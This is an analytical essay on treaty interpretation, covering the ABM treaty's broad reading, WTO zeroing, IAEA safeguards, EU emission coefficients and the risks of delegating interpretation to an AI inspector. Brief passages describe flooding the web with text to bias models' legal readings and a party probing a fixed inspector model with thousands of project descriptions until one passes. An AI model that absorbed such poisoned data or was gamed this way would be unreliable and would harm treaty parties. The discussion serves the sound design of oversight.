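The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and no independent body to judge compliance. Both gave up nearly all defences against long-range missiles, because defences on one side would lead the other to build more missiles. In Article V, reproduced in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, each promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

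The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty knew that lasers might one day do the job of interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D in their *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) provides that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and agreement. It leaves open whether a party could test a laser in orbit in the meantime.

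On the narrow reading, "currently" shows that Article II only gives examples, so Article V covers lasers too. On the broad reading, Article II covers only the technology of 1972, and Statement D is the only rule for anything newer. Each reading is named for how much it allows.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test a laser defence at a fixed site on an agreed test range | allowed | allowed |
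| Test a laser defence in orbit | forbidden | allowed |
| Deploy a laser defence | forbidden unless the parties agree | forbidden unless the parties agree |

The second row became important after 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan for a nationwide missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In a television interview on 6 October 1985, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, described testing and development with new physical concepts as "approved and authorized by the treaty". He had not consulted the Soviet Union or the Senate beforehand.

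The narrow reading is the better one, though the text leaves some doubt. There is a respectable argument for the broad reading. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper on the CIA's website, points out that if Article II already covered lasers, the treaty would already restrict their deployment and Statement D would be superfluous. Lawyers generally avoid readings that make a passage redundant. But the opening of Statement D gives its purpose as to "insure fulfillment" of the existing duty not to deploy, and a passage written to reinforce a duty will naturally overlap with it. The broad reading also leaves Article V with little effect, since the article's ban on space-based systems would cover orbiting rockets and radars but not the weapons best suited to space.

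Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, called the legal question ambiguous in a secret memorandum to McFarlane the day after the interview. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he argued for caution on practical grounds, because the traditional reading already allowed the planned five-year, $26 billion research programme and the United States would gain nothing yet from changing it.

The new reading could also weaken the American complaint that the Soviet Union was building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet defence relied on the wording alone of an exception for radars that track objects in space, while the American case relied on the purpose of the treaty as a whole. If the United States read Statement D in isolation, it would find it harder to object when the Soviet Union read the exception that way.

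The Soviet Union said that the American programme would violate the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. Many European allies also objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The United States considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep to the narrow one in practice. Some officials wanted to go further, and a document published by the US State Department records a suggestion to adopt "an interpretation broader than the broad interpretation", because the case for one mixed design was inconclusive even under the broad reading.

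### The Senate's reply

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent before the president can ratify a treaty, and the Senate consented to this one in 1972 after hearing what the Nixon administration said it meant. *The Treaty Power* is an account by two opponents of the broad reading, Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee at the time, and John Ritch, who worked for the Foreign Relations Committee.

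Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad reading by arguing that the negotiating record, hundreds of pages of classified American memoranda, showed that the Soviets had never agreed to ban the testing of new technologies. At first he said the 1972 testimony also supported him. When senators showed that it did not, he blamed "young lawyers" on his staff and argued that the testimony was ambiguous. He also argued that a president may legally disregard much of what an earlier administration told the Senate when interpreting a treaty.

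Senator Sam Nunn published a detailed rebuttal of the factual claim in 1987. That year he and Senator Carl Levin attached an amendment to the defence budget bill. The amendment blocked any test that only the broad reading would have permitted, but it did not resolve which reading was legally correct.

The Senate took up the legal claim in May 1988, when it consented to the INF Treaty on land-based missiles. It attached a condition, drafted by Biden, requiring the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time. That understanding is based first on the treaty's text and then on the executive's authoritative statements to the Senate. A president can adopt a different reading only if the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a law.

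The condition limits what a president can do alone, but it doesn't establish what the two countries agreed. Under the Vienna rules, a treaty's interpretation depends on the agreement between the parties, and American officials could have told the Senate something that Soviet negotiators never accepted. The Soviet Union had no vote on the condition and could not take the dispute over lasers to a court. It could only protest, raise the matter in a joint commission, or leave the treaty.

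Nitze also explored a negotiated solution. In a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he and John Rhinelander, a legal adviser to the original negotiators, agreed that the central issue was what counted as a "component", rather than the choice between the broad and narrow readings. Nitze had discussed with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov a list of technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, with a capability threshold for each. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, capping the product of power in watts and antenna area in square metres at three million. The new thresholds would have had the faults of any proxy, but both sides would have agreed to them.

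The broad reading ended with a change of government. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) reported in July 1993 that Thomas Graham, the acting head of the US arms control agency, had written in a letter that the narrow reading was correct "without regard to the technology utilized". The administration also withdrew earlier American proposals to amend the treaty (Clinton Administration, *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*, 2021). It sought an agreement with the other parties that would separate permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted defences.

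President George W. Bush took the remaining option and withdrew from the treaty. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left six months later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Withdrawal also freed Russia from the treaty. Reinterpretation had been attractive in 1985 because it could have given the United States the right to test in orbit while still holding the Soviet Union to the treaty's other limits.

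### Zeroing and the trade judges

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking the trade agreements, a panel hears the case. Until 2019, either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members made the final ruling. Under the WTO's rules, their rulings could not "add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements. This rule is hard to apply because one member may think an interpretation identifies an obligation already in the text, while another thinks it adds a new one.

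The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) accused the Appellate Body of changing agreements through interpretation. The USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) says the United States had expressed such concerns for more than 20 years. One of its main grievances concerned a calculation method called zeroing.

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home. The importing country may charge a duty to offset the difference. Let *N* be the normal value and *P*ᵢ the price of each export sale. The average dumping margin is

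Σ(*N* − *P*ᵢ) / Σ*P*ᵢ

An authority that uses zeroing replaces every negative difference with zero:

Σ max(0, *N* − *P*ᵢ) / Σ*P*ᵢ

Suppose a company sells a machine for $100 at home and exports three, for $80, $100 and $120. The differences are $20, $0 and −$20, which cancel out, so the margin is zero. Zeroing counts the −$20 as $0, so the $120 sale no longer offsets the $80 one and the margin is 20/300, or about 6.7%. A step that most people would take for bookkeeping thus determines whether the same sales lead to no duty or a substantial one.

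The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement doesn't mention zeroing. It requires "a fair comparison" and, for one method, a comparison that includes "all comparable export transactions". The Appellate Body first ruled against zeroing in 2001, in a case India brought against the European Union over bed linen. The ruling is persuasive for that method, because an authority that treats a $120 sale as a $100 sale has not really included it. The Appellate Body then extended its objection to other methods that the United States used, where the wording supports the objection less clearly. Several panels accepted the American practice in those cases, but the Appellate Body overruled them.

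The American case rests largely on a provision found only in the Anti-Dumping Agreement. If a clause has more than one permissible interpretation, panels must uphold a national authority that relied on one of them. The Appellate Body held that no permissible interpretation allowed the disputed forms of zeroing, but this is difficult to defend when several panels of trade specialists had read the text as the United States did. The zeroing rulings are therefore stronger evidence of overreach than the number of American defeats alone.

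The Appellate Body also had defenders. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists their arguments, including the Appellate Body's lack of resources, the vagueness of the agreements and the flexibility inherent in treaty interpretation. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a much blunter defense published on a trade-law blog, calls the American report "sophomoric", accuses the USTR of chronically violating WTO rules itself, and describes the complaint as a demand that tribunals tolerate protectionism. American motives may well have been protectionist, but that doesn't show that the Appellate Body read the zeroing provisions correctly.

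The United States had little chance of reversing the rulings through normal procedures. An appeal ruling took effect unless every member, including the one that had won, agreed to reject it. The members can adopt an official interpretation, but only by a three-quarters majority, and most of them export goods that zeroing makes more expensive. Amending the agreement is harder still. Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of the dispute system had contributed to a lack of balance in the organization. She quoted US trade representative Robert Lighthizer's complaint that members tried to win through lawsuits what they could never get by negotiating.

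The United States gradually gave up most forms of zeroing, then blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Appointments need the agreement of all WTO members, so any one of them can veto a candidate. By December 2019 the American vetoes had left the body with too few adjudicators to hear an appeal, and it has not functioned since. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *The WTO Does Not Abide by Its Own Rules* recounts the vetoes and supports the complaint behind them.

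This did not restore the rules as Washington understood them. A government that loses before a panel can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which prevents the panel's ruling from becoming binding. Some members have set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, without the United States. In Hart's terms, one player removed the scorer because it objected to the scorer's decisions, and the other players also lost the benefit of final decisions.

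### From a checklist to judgement

The IAEA can choose how it checks compliance, and a change of method can matter as much to a state as a change in its obligations. For many years, inspectors followed uniform criteria based on the type of plant and on significant quantities of nuclear material, so two countries with the same reactor could expect the same inspections.

Iraq passed these inspections. IAEA staff regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found it in place, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The world learned the extent of the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War. The inspectors had made no measurement error, but their criterion covered only whether a state's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete.

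Many people had believed that the IAEA had no legal authority to look for undeclared nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls this belief "ill-founded". The text of the standard inspection agreement supports that view, because it covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Looking for undeclared material therefore fits the original obligation better than checking only declared material did, even though states experienced it as something new.

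The agency's response developed into the state-level concept. Inspectors consider a country as a whole, work out how it could obtain material for a weapon, and concentrate on the most plausible routes. Suppose two countries have identical research reactors, but the second also has uranium mines and engineers who have worked on enrichment. The old criteria would treat the reactors alike. Under the state-level concept, inspectors might spend more time in the second country and look well beyond its reactor. NTI's *IAEA Safeguards Reaching Safeguards Conclusions* explains that the IAEA also revised how it reaches its yearly safeguards conclusions after discovering undeclared nuclear activities in Iraq and North Korea.

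Russia has been the most persistent critic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russian officials had been asking at board meetings since 2012 whether information from third parties would make inspections biased and subjective. Other governments wanted to know which states would face the new approach, whether the agency could vet so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run. Hibbs (2020) writes that the United States and Russia had increasingly disagreed about the changes for about a decade.

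Part of this quarrel reflects wider rivalry, but the objection has merit. Judging which country deserves suspicion leaves room to favour an ally, which a checklist does not. The information behind such a judgement may also come from a rival's intelligence service. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026) that the agency cannot independently verify intelligence. He accepts intelligence as a reason to ask questions, provided that inspectors obtain further evidence before they act. He also notes that much of the momentum for the new approach came from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories, which made it easier for Moscow to see the method as an American project.

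Rauf's condition addresses the strongest version of the Russian complaint about evidence, but it does less about where inspectors look. If they investigate one country more thoroughly than another, they will find more irregularities in the first, even if both are equally honest and every finding is accurate.

Unusually, the IAEA's staff developed the state-level concept and began to apply it before member states debated it. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) traces the argument through changes in the agency's vocabulary, in an attempt to remove "some of the toxic elements of the debate". In 2014 the agency's board took note of a long explanation of the concept from the staff, which is weaker than voting to approve it.

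Russia still insists on that difference. Its mission to the United Nations maintains that the board must receive and decide on a comprehensive report, and that state-level approaches remain "merely an experiment" until then. Russia has a seat on the board but no veto, so it has been unable to stop them. Individual countries can limit their reach by refusing an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

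### How 80 milligrams became 168

Officials in the European Union relaxed a precise limit without changing its number. EU legislators had set the Euro 6 standard, which allowed a new diesel car to emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted far more on the road. In 2015 investigators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them.

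The European Commission, the EU's executive, introduced tests on real roads with portable instruments. As the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts, it applied correction coefficients to the Euro 6 limits to allow for what it called statistical and technical uncertainties. For a transitional period the coefficient was 2.1, and afterwards 1.5:

80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

80 × 1.5 = 120 mg/km

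Some allowance for measurement error is reasonable, as it was for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. If a portable instrument could read up to 30% too high, a car that emits exactly 80 milligrams might show 104. A pass mark of 104 would protect every lawful car, and any further increase would protect only cars that exceed the limit. The Commission's own figures also suggest that the allowance may have covered more than measurement error. If 40 milligrams was enough in the long run, the additional 48 in the transitional period needed another justification, such as a large expected improvement in the instruments. DW describes the aim as giving manufacturers more leeway, and Courthouse News reports that the Commission gave in to pressure from industry.

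Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which wanted cleaner air, challenged the coefficients. On 13 December 2018 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled largely in their favour. An Advocate General, who advises the higher Court of Justice, summarised the reasoning in an opinion: by setting the coefficients too high, the Commission had "de facto amended" a standard that only the legislature could change. The General Court thus treated the test as part of the rule. Manufacturers design cars to pass the test, so a pass mark of 168 has much the same effect as a limit of 168, whatever limit the legislation states.

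Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice set the ruling aside (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022). It held that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. The General Court had found that the regulation did directly concern them because it affected their powers to restrict traffic, according to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others*. The higher court's decision left no binding answer on whether the Commission could lawfully multiply the limit.

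The cities therefore could not undo the coefficients in court. The European Parliament could have vetoed the regulation in February 2016, but narrowly declined to. National governments can challenge such a regulation without proving that it directly concerns them, but the two that appealed sided with the Commission.

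## Does delegating interpretation to a model rewrite the agreement?

In the disputes over missile defence, zeroing and diesel cars, the losing side could name the official or tribunal whose reading it rejected. If an AI inspector interprets the text, an agreement might change although nobody decided to change it. The argument for this worry has five steps:

1. The text of an agreement leaves some cases open.
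2. An inspector has to return a verdict in those cases too.
3. The verdict then follows from the model's training, not from anything the parties consented to.
4. Once governments and companies act on such verdicts, the verdicts become the working meaning of the rule.
5. The agreement has therefore changed without an amendment.

### Open cases and the need to answer

Most people accept that texts leave some cases open, but the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which a judge finds by asking which principles best fit and justify the law as a whole. If so, a model that finds that answer adds nothing to the agreement. But parties often leave a word open because they disagree about the principle behind it. Even if a right answer exists, if nobody can check an inspector's answer, the inspector has as much power as one that makes its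 answer up.

The claim that an inspector must answer is weaker, because whether it must answer is a design choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that courts can avoid settling a question by ruling narrowly on the facts or by turning away a dispute that is not yet ripe for decision. Rowstron's auditor could also avoid settling a question, by answering "unsure".

An inspector that reports only violations gives outsiders no such signal. It may have clear evidence of what a site did but no clear rule that covers it. If it then reports nothing, the other parties can't tell the case from one of plain compliance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this a loss of residuals, meaning that a borderline case gets a definite label and the fact that it was borderline disappears.

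Staying silent in every doubtful case is also an interpretive policy, since it gives the inspected party the benefit of every open term. This policy has support in an old maxim that unclear treaty terms should be read to restrict states as little as possible. Tribunals seldom rely on the maxim now, and another party may have signed because it expected a broader restriction. The choice of policy matters more as inspections multiply. If an inspector makes 6,000 checks a year and 1 in 100 raises an open question, the inspector settles 60 such questions annually.

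Choosing one reading of an ambiguous text can be acceptable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that a model often has to do so to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes a particular harm.

### Where the reading comes from

Human officials also choose between readings of a rule, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating a model differently. People can easily ask it any number of questions, so a single tendency in the model affects all the answers. They are more likely to treat its answer as final, whereas they might use a colleague's answer to inform their own thinking. And institutions usually interpret rules through known procedures, with named authors, stated reasons and a route of appeal.

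An AI inspector is designed to apply one reading at every site, and people are more likely to accept its verdict as final when it comes without reasoning they can dispute. The lack of procedure is easier to fix, because treaty parties could require reasons and allow appeals. This objection is therefore more about a badly designed institution than about models.

Without such procedures, the power to settle meaning passes from people who must answer for their readings to the people who design and deploy the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this displacement of interpretive authority. Designers have to decide, for example, whether a system should stick closely to a law's text or follow its purpose (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the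 method of interpretation among the design decisions for an AI system that obeys the law. For a model acting as an inspector, an engineer in one of the party states might make that decision while preparing training data, without knowing that a treaty depended on it.

The decision is also hard to see from outside. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "normative smuggling" when a model's criteria replace the user's own reasons and the result looks neutral. Counting defensive tools as offensive is a judgment about how much risk to accept, but when a model labels them a "violation", the label looks like a measurement.

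Separately trained models often disagree about the same rule, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues take as a sign that several readings are reasonable. They argue that agreement among models might be more troubling, because one reading would then look like the only correct one.

Training data can also lead a model to weigh sources differently than the law does. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses a concern raised by law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who suspect that a model's legal answers depend more on the volume of its training data than on where the data came from. For example, two governments might issue three joint statements that a ban does not cover defensive tools, while 3,000 news articles and campaign reports assume that it does. Under the Vienna rules, the joint statements are strong evidence of what the treaty means and the articles and reports count for very little, but a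 model that went by volume would give the articles and reports more weight.

Such a weakness would give governments a motive to publish large amounts of text that supports their own reading. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a political precedent, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. Studies in 2025 found that the network was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Such campaigns have so far aimed mostly at political opinion, not law. An inspector could rely only on authenticated records of what the parties have said and done. That would protect the records, but the model would still interpret them with a sense of "offensive" that it learned from the open internet.

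A verdict also depends on the treaty's text, which settles many cases regardless of the model's training, and on instructions, which can narrow the possible readings in the rest. Kolt and colleagues argue that methods of legal interpretation could guide a model's discretion more openly than the specifications AI companies now write. An instruction still selects a reading, but the parties can see it and object to it, which is much harder with training data. The third step therefore holds only for the part of interpretation that the parties leave unspecified.

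### How verdicts become the working meaning

People adjust to an inspector whether or not its verdicts have legal force. If it never reports AI systems that break into clients' networks to test them, companies will build such systems and their lawyers will cite the inspector's record. A later decision to treat these systems as violations would destroy the companies' investments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this interpretive lock-in, where a model's first reading becomes hard to reconsider once other people reuse it. Engineers could make this lock-in worse by training the next inspector on the previous one's verdicts.

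Even correct verdicts can change how a rule works. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss research on replacing selective enforcement of the GDPR with automated monitoring. Rules that authorities rarely enforce would start to have real effects, even where legislators never intended them to be applied so strictly. A treaty whose drafters expected inspectors to visit a few sites a year could likewise become far more demanding if software checked every site.

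Verdicts can also affect the treaty's legal meaning only if they count as subsequent practice, which the Vienna rules take into account. Under the conclusions that the UN General Assembly annexed to its resolution, only the parties' own conduct has that status. In its commentaries on those conclusions, the International Law Commission (2018) calls the parties "the masters of the treaty" and excludes the acts of technical advisory bodies and the pronouncements of independent monitoring bodies. But a state can act through private entities, so a verdict could count as the state's own conduct if the state had delegated public authority to the inspector's operator.

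| What happens | Likely status of the reading |
|---|---|
| The inspector clears a site and reports nothing | not practice, and no basis for agreement, because the other parties do not know the reading |
| An independent treaty body publishes a verdict | not practice, but it may help in assessing what the parties do |
| One government adopts the verdict as an official accusation | practice of that party, which is a supplementary means of interpretation |
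| All parties knowingly apply the reading | may establish their agreement about the meaning |

The closest precedent for a confidential machine report is a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over the river island of Kasikili/Sedudu. As the International Law Commission recounts, one party had commissioned a technical expert's report, which remained internal. The International Court of Justice held that the report did not establish any agreement between the parties, though it could support conclusions the court had reached by other means.

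The court also considered whether a local tribe's regular use of the island counted as practice. It would have counted only if the authorities on one side had believed that the treaty boundary ran south of the island, and those on the other side had known and accepted this. A machine's verdict would similarly count only if governments knew and accepted the interpretation behind it.

Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. In the 1962 *Temple of Preah Vihear* case between Cambodia and Thailand, the court relied heavily on Thailand's failure to respond to clear French assertions of sovereignty over the area. Many lawyers assume that the line on the French map differed from the boundary agreed in the treaty, although the court left this open. A government that learned of an inspector's interpretation and let others rely on it for years could therefore find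 it hard to object later.

The UN conclusions give states more protection where a treaty has a body of independent experts, by barring the presumption that a silent state accepts the body's interpretation. This protection does not directly cover an AI inspector, which is not such a body. But the case for extending it to one is at least as strong, since no foreign ministry can answer thousands of automated verdicts.

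Under the rules on awareness and silence, an inspector that reports only violations can change what a ban means in practice without changing what it means in law. If it reads the ban narrowly and clears a site, companies may come to rely on the result, but the reading can hardly become law because other governments never learn of it. If it reads the ban broadly and reports a violation, everyone learns of it, but the accused government will usually protest and so prevent agreement on that reading.

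If governments do accept the readings, the number of verdicts could matter, because the weight of practice depends partly on how clear, specific and repeated it is. *Treaty-Following AI* estimates that an AI agent acting for a state could make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year. If these counted as state practice, they might protect a treaty's meaning against planted evidence. The paper acknowledges that this is contentious. The same volume of decisions could just as easily entrench a mistake.

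### Has the agreement changed?

The final step goes further than the law allows. At the conference that drew up the Vienna Convention, governments voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have allowed later practice to modify a treaty. International courts have mostly avoided recognising such modification since.

However, the International Law Commission concedes that interpretation and amendment are sometimes almost impossible to separate. The International Court of Justice has relied on the parties' conduct to accept readings that were hard to reconcile with a treaty's words. The parties may also have intended a term's meaning to evolve. If they meant "offensive cyber operations" to cover whatever techniques attackers invented, applying the term to a new technique would carry out the agreement rather than alter it.

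A model's verdicts therefore do not amend a treaty by themselves, but they can change what a party can do without being accused of a violation. Governments may care more about the accusation than the obligation, particularly if no court can tell them what the obligation requires.

### Checking oneself and accusing others

*Treaty-Following AI* addresses the worry about consent. The agents it proposes would apply the Vienna rules only to their own planned actions. Those rules do not specify who may interpret a treaty, so they do not expressly exclude a model. According to the paper, the objection that "good faith" refers to a mental state machines lack would only complicate the use of the rules. The paper treats an agent's reading as an internal compliance check that binds no third party.

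This reply works well when an agent is too strict, because the harm falls on the state that deployed it. That state loses some time if the agent refuses to run a lawful project, but it can correct the agent. An agent that is too lenient may harm other parties, though they remain free to complain.

An inspector's verdict, by contrast, usually concerns someone else's conduct. If the accuser might stop chip deliveries or leave the treaty because of the verdict, the accused government cannot dismiss it as an internal check. The reply does cover one use of an inspector, since a party could run a copy on its own sites to find problems before the official inspection.

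### Consent in advance

Parties can also agree beforehand to accept a known interpreter, as they do when they submit a dispute to arbitration. The Vienna rules allow this, since parties may adopt special meanings and their own rules of interpretation. If the parties tested a model, fixed its version and named it in the treaty, its readings would follow from their consent as well as its training. This is the best answer to the argument, provided the parties know what they are accepting.

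Testing can tell them only part of that. Suppose negotiators agree on the answers to 1,000 test cases and the model gets every one right. If its true error rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be

(1 − *p*)^1000

which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The negotiators can therefore be fairly confident that the model errs less often than that on similar cases. But the result says little about cases nobody foresaw, and negotiators will find it hardest to agree on answers for the terms they left open on purpose.

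Consent to a procedure can still bind a state to results it dislikes, as it does in arbitration. But arbitrators usually give reasons, and a losing state can sometimes challenge an award on the ground that they exceeded their powers. If a model's output indicates a violation, the accused party would need similar reasons and a similar way to challenge the finding. An updated model might also interpret the same clause differently, so consent to one version should not automatically extend to the next.

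### Courts drift too

Human tribunals can also depart from the agreements they interpret. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that the WTO's dispute panels and Appellate Body came to play a much larger role in interpretation than the agreement had formally given them. It warns that any tribunal that strays too far from the parties' intentions could drive them out of a treaty. Critics of AI inspectors sometimes compare them with an ideal interpreter who never departs from the original agreement. To establish that models are worse than human tribunals, they need to show that models stray further or that their departures are harder to correct.

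The more plausible complaint is that a model's interpretations are hard to correct. The Appellate Body published its reasons for rejecting zeroing, so American lawyers could identify the step they disputed. Kolt and colleagues consider giving reasons one of the main strengths of legal institutions, and note that current methods of explaining a model's outputs are often unreliable. When an inspector's operator replaces one model with another, more frequent accusations may be the only visible sign that the new model interprets the rules differently.

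A model that nobody updates might change its interpretation less than a court, because judges retire and their successors may disagree with them. Given the same instructions and evidence, the model should apply much the same interpretation in year ten as in year one. This is an advantage in routine cases, especially for governments that fear activist judges.

A fixed model is less suitable in other respects. The Vienna rules require an interpreter to consider the parties' later agreements, so someone has to keep giving the model new documents, and each one can affect its verdicts on unrelated clauses. Unlike a court, a fixed model can't overrule its own mistakes, so it will repeat them. A party with a copy of the model could also try thousands of versions of a project description until one passed, much as Volkswagen designed its software around a known laboratory test.

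### The best reading and a convenient one

Government lawyers often look for a defensible reading that also suits their client. *Treaty-Following AI* contrasts such a reading with the "best" one, which a neutral judge would reach. It says states probably would not want agents that ignored their interests when choosing among defensible readings. If each agent considered its own state's interests, two states' agents might apply the same clause differently. The paper suggests that the parties could tolerate this if the differences were small and both agents respected the core of the obligation.

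An inspector that chose readings this way would be advocating for one party while appearing impartial. Finding the best reading is also difficult, because an open term may not have a single best one. A more cautious inspector would report a violation only if the conduct breached the rule under every defensible reading.

In the invented clause against training AI "for offensive cyber operations", "for" could refer to the developer's aim or cover any system plainly suited to attack. A security company that trains a powerful break-in tool to test its clients' networks breaches the clause only on the second reading, so the cautious inspector would not report it. An intelligence agency that trains a model to steal foreign officials' passwords, and records that purpose, breaches the clause on either reading.

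The cautious approach would also clear a developer that built an attack tool and left no evidence of its aim. Somebody would still have to decide which readings are defensible, and an accused government would have a strong incentive to invent one in its favor.

Bias is hard to prove when every verdict is defensible on its own. Suppose there are 40 open cases in which one reading favours country A and the other favours country B, and the inspector sides with A in 30. If each side had an even chance in every case, A would do at least that well only about once in 900 sets of 40. But the parties would need a list of the open cases to make this calculation, and verdicts alone do not provide one.

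Testers could also swap the countries' names in the files and see whether the verdicts changed. That would expose favouritism towards a name, but not a reading of the rule that burdens an activity only one country carries out. For example, if A trains its models in a few huge data centres and B uses many small ones, a reading that counts only computation at a single site would favour B whatever names were in the files.

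## Ways to keep the parties in charge of meaning

An inspector has less power over a treaty's meaning if the parties make the final decision themselves. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty designed its monitoring system this way. A worldwide network of sensors records tens of thousands of earthquakes, mine blasts and other events a year, and a data centre in Vienna screens them automatically. The treaty's protocol, published by the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2023), reserves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" for the states, so the centre never rules that an event was a nuclear explosion.

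### How the test ban's screening works

An annex to the protocol lists measurements that the centre may use to screen events. For seismic events, these include location, depth and the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave magnitude. For events at sea, they include signs of the pulsing gas bubble that an underwater explosion creates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 2 to the Protocol* notes that the list is not exhaustive. The annex contains no cut-off values. The centre's operating manual sets the criteria, so technicians can improve them without amending the treaty.

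Depth is useful because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. The magnitude ratio compares waves that pass through the Earth's interior (body waves) with waves that travel along its surface. For a given body-wave magnitude, earthquakes tend to have a larger surface-wave magnitude than underground explosions (Selby, 2015, *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*). Seismologists have observed this pattern but still don't fully understand the physics behind it.

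Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, describe the centre's procedure for sorting events:

1. If the body-wave magnitude is below 3.5, the software labels the event "not considered".
2. For a larger event, it calculates a score on each criterion for which it has data. If it can't calculate any, it labels the event "insufficient data".
3. If any score is above zero, it labels the event "screened out", meaning consistent with a natural or non-nuclear cause.
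4. If no score is above zero, it labels the event "not screened out".

The network has recorded between 34,000 and 39,000 events in most years since 2009. The table applies the typical share of each label to a year with 36,000 events.

| Label | Share | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% | 11,520 |
| Not considered | 35% | 12,600 |
| Insufficient data | 19% | 6,840 |
| Not screened out | 14% | 5,040 |

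"Not screened out" is a much weaker claim than "nuclear explosion", since nearly all of those 5,040 events have ordinary causes. Screening out a real test would be a more serious mistake than keeping an ordinary event. The centre calculates a further score, which compares two kinds of seismic wave recorded fairly close to the event, but does not use it because a working group decided that it might screen out an explosion. To allow for measurement error, the software can also require a specified level of confidence before it screens an event out, according to *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*.

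The procedure nevertheless nearly failed on North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009. The event had a body-wave magnitude of 4.5 and a surface-wave magnitude of 3.6, which left it only just "not screened out". Koch (2010), in *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes*, found clear surface waves at stations that the centre had not used. Including their data would have raised the surface-wave magnitude, and under the rules of the time the software would most likely have screened out a nuclear test, because the criterion fitted explosions at that site badly. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) also mention reports that the criterion failed to identify some North Korean explosions.

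Such a mistake need not mislead anyone, because states receive the raw data as well as the labels. A state can also have the centre apply the state's own screening criteria for free, and the result counts as the state's product. Few states seem to rely on the standard filter. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full bulletin of events and 15 to the screened bulletin.

The drawback is that nobody gives an authoritative answer, as the American accusation against China in 2026 showed. If the treaty were in force, its Executive Council could order an on-site inspection and then consider whether a breach had occurred, but governments would still be making the decision.

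This arrangement would only partly work for an AI inspector. States can overrule the data centre because they have the same seismograms, but the barrier around an AI inspector would hide the data from them. To judge a case themselves, the parties would need at least a description of it with the secrets removed.

### A verdict of "undetermined"

An inspector could return "violation", "no violation" or "undetermined", and send the undetermined cases to the parties. Suppose it examines 1,000 difficult cases, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are breaches, and gives each a score. The scores of lawful cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of breaches follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With only two verdicts, the inspector reports every case above 1.5. With three, it refers every case within a distance *w* of 1.5. For lawful cases and breaches alike,

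chance of a wrong verdict = Φ(−(1.5 + *w*))

chance of referral = Φ(1.5 + *w*) − Φ(1.5 − *w*)

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

| *w* | Lawful cases reported as violations | Breaches cleared | Cases referred to the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 136 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 302 |
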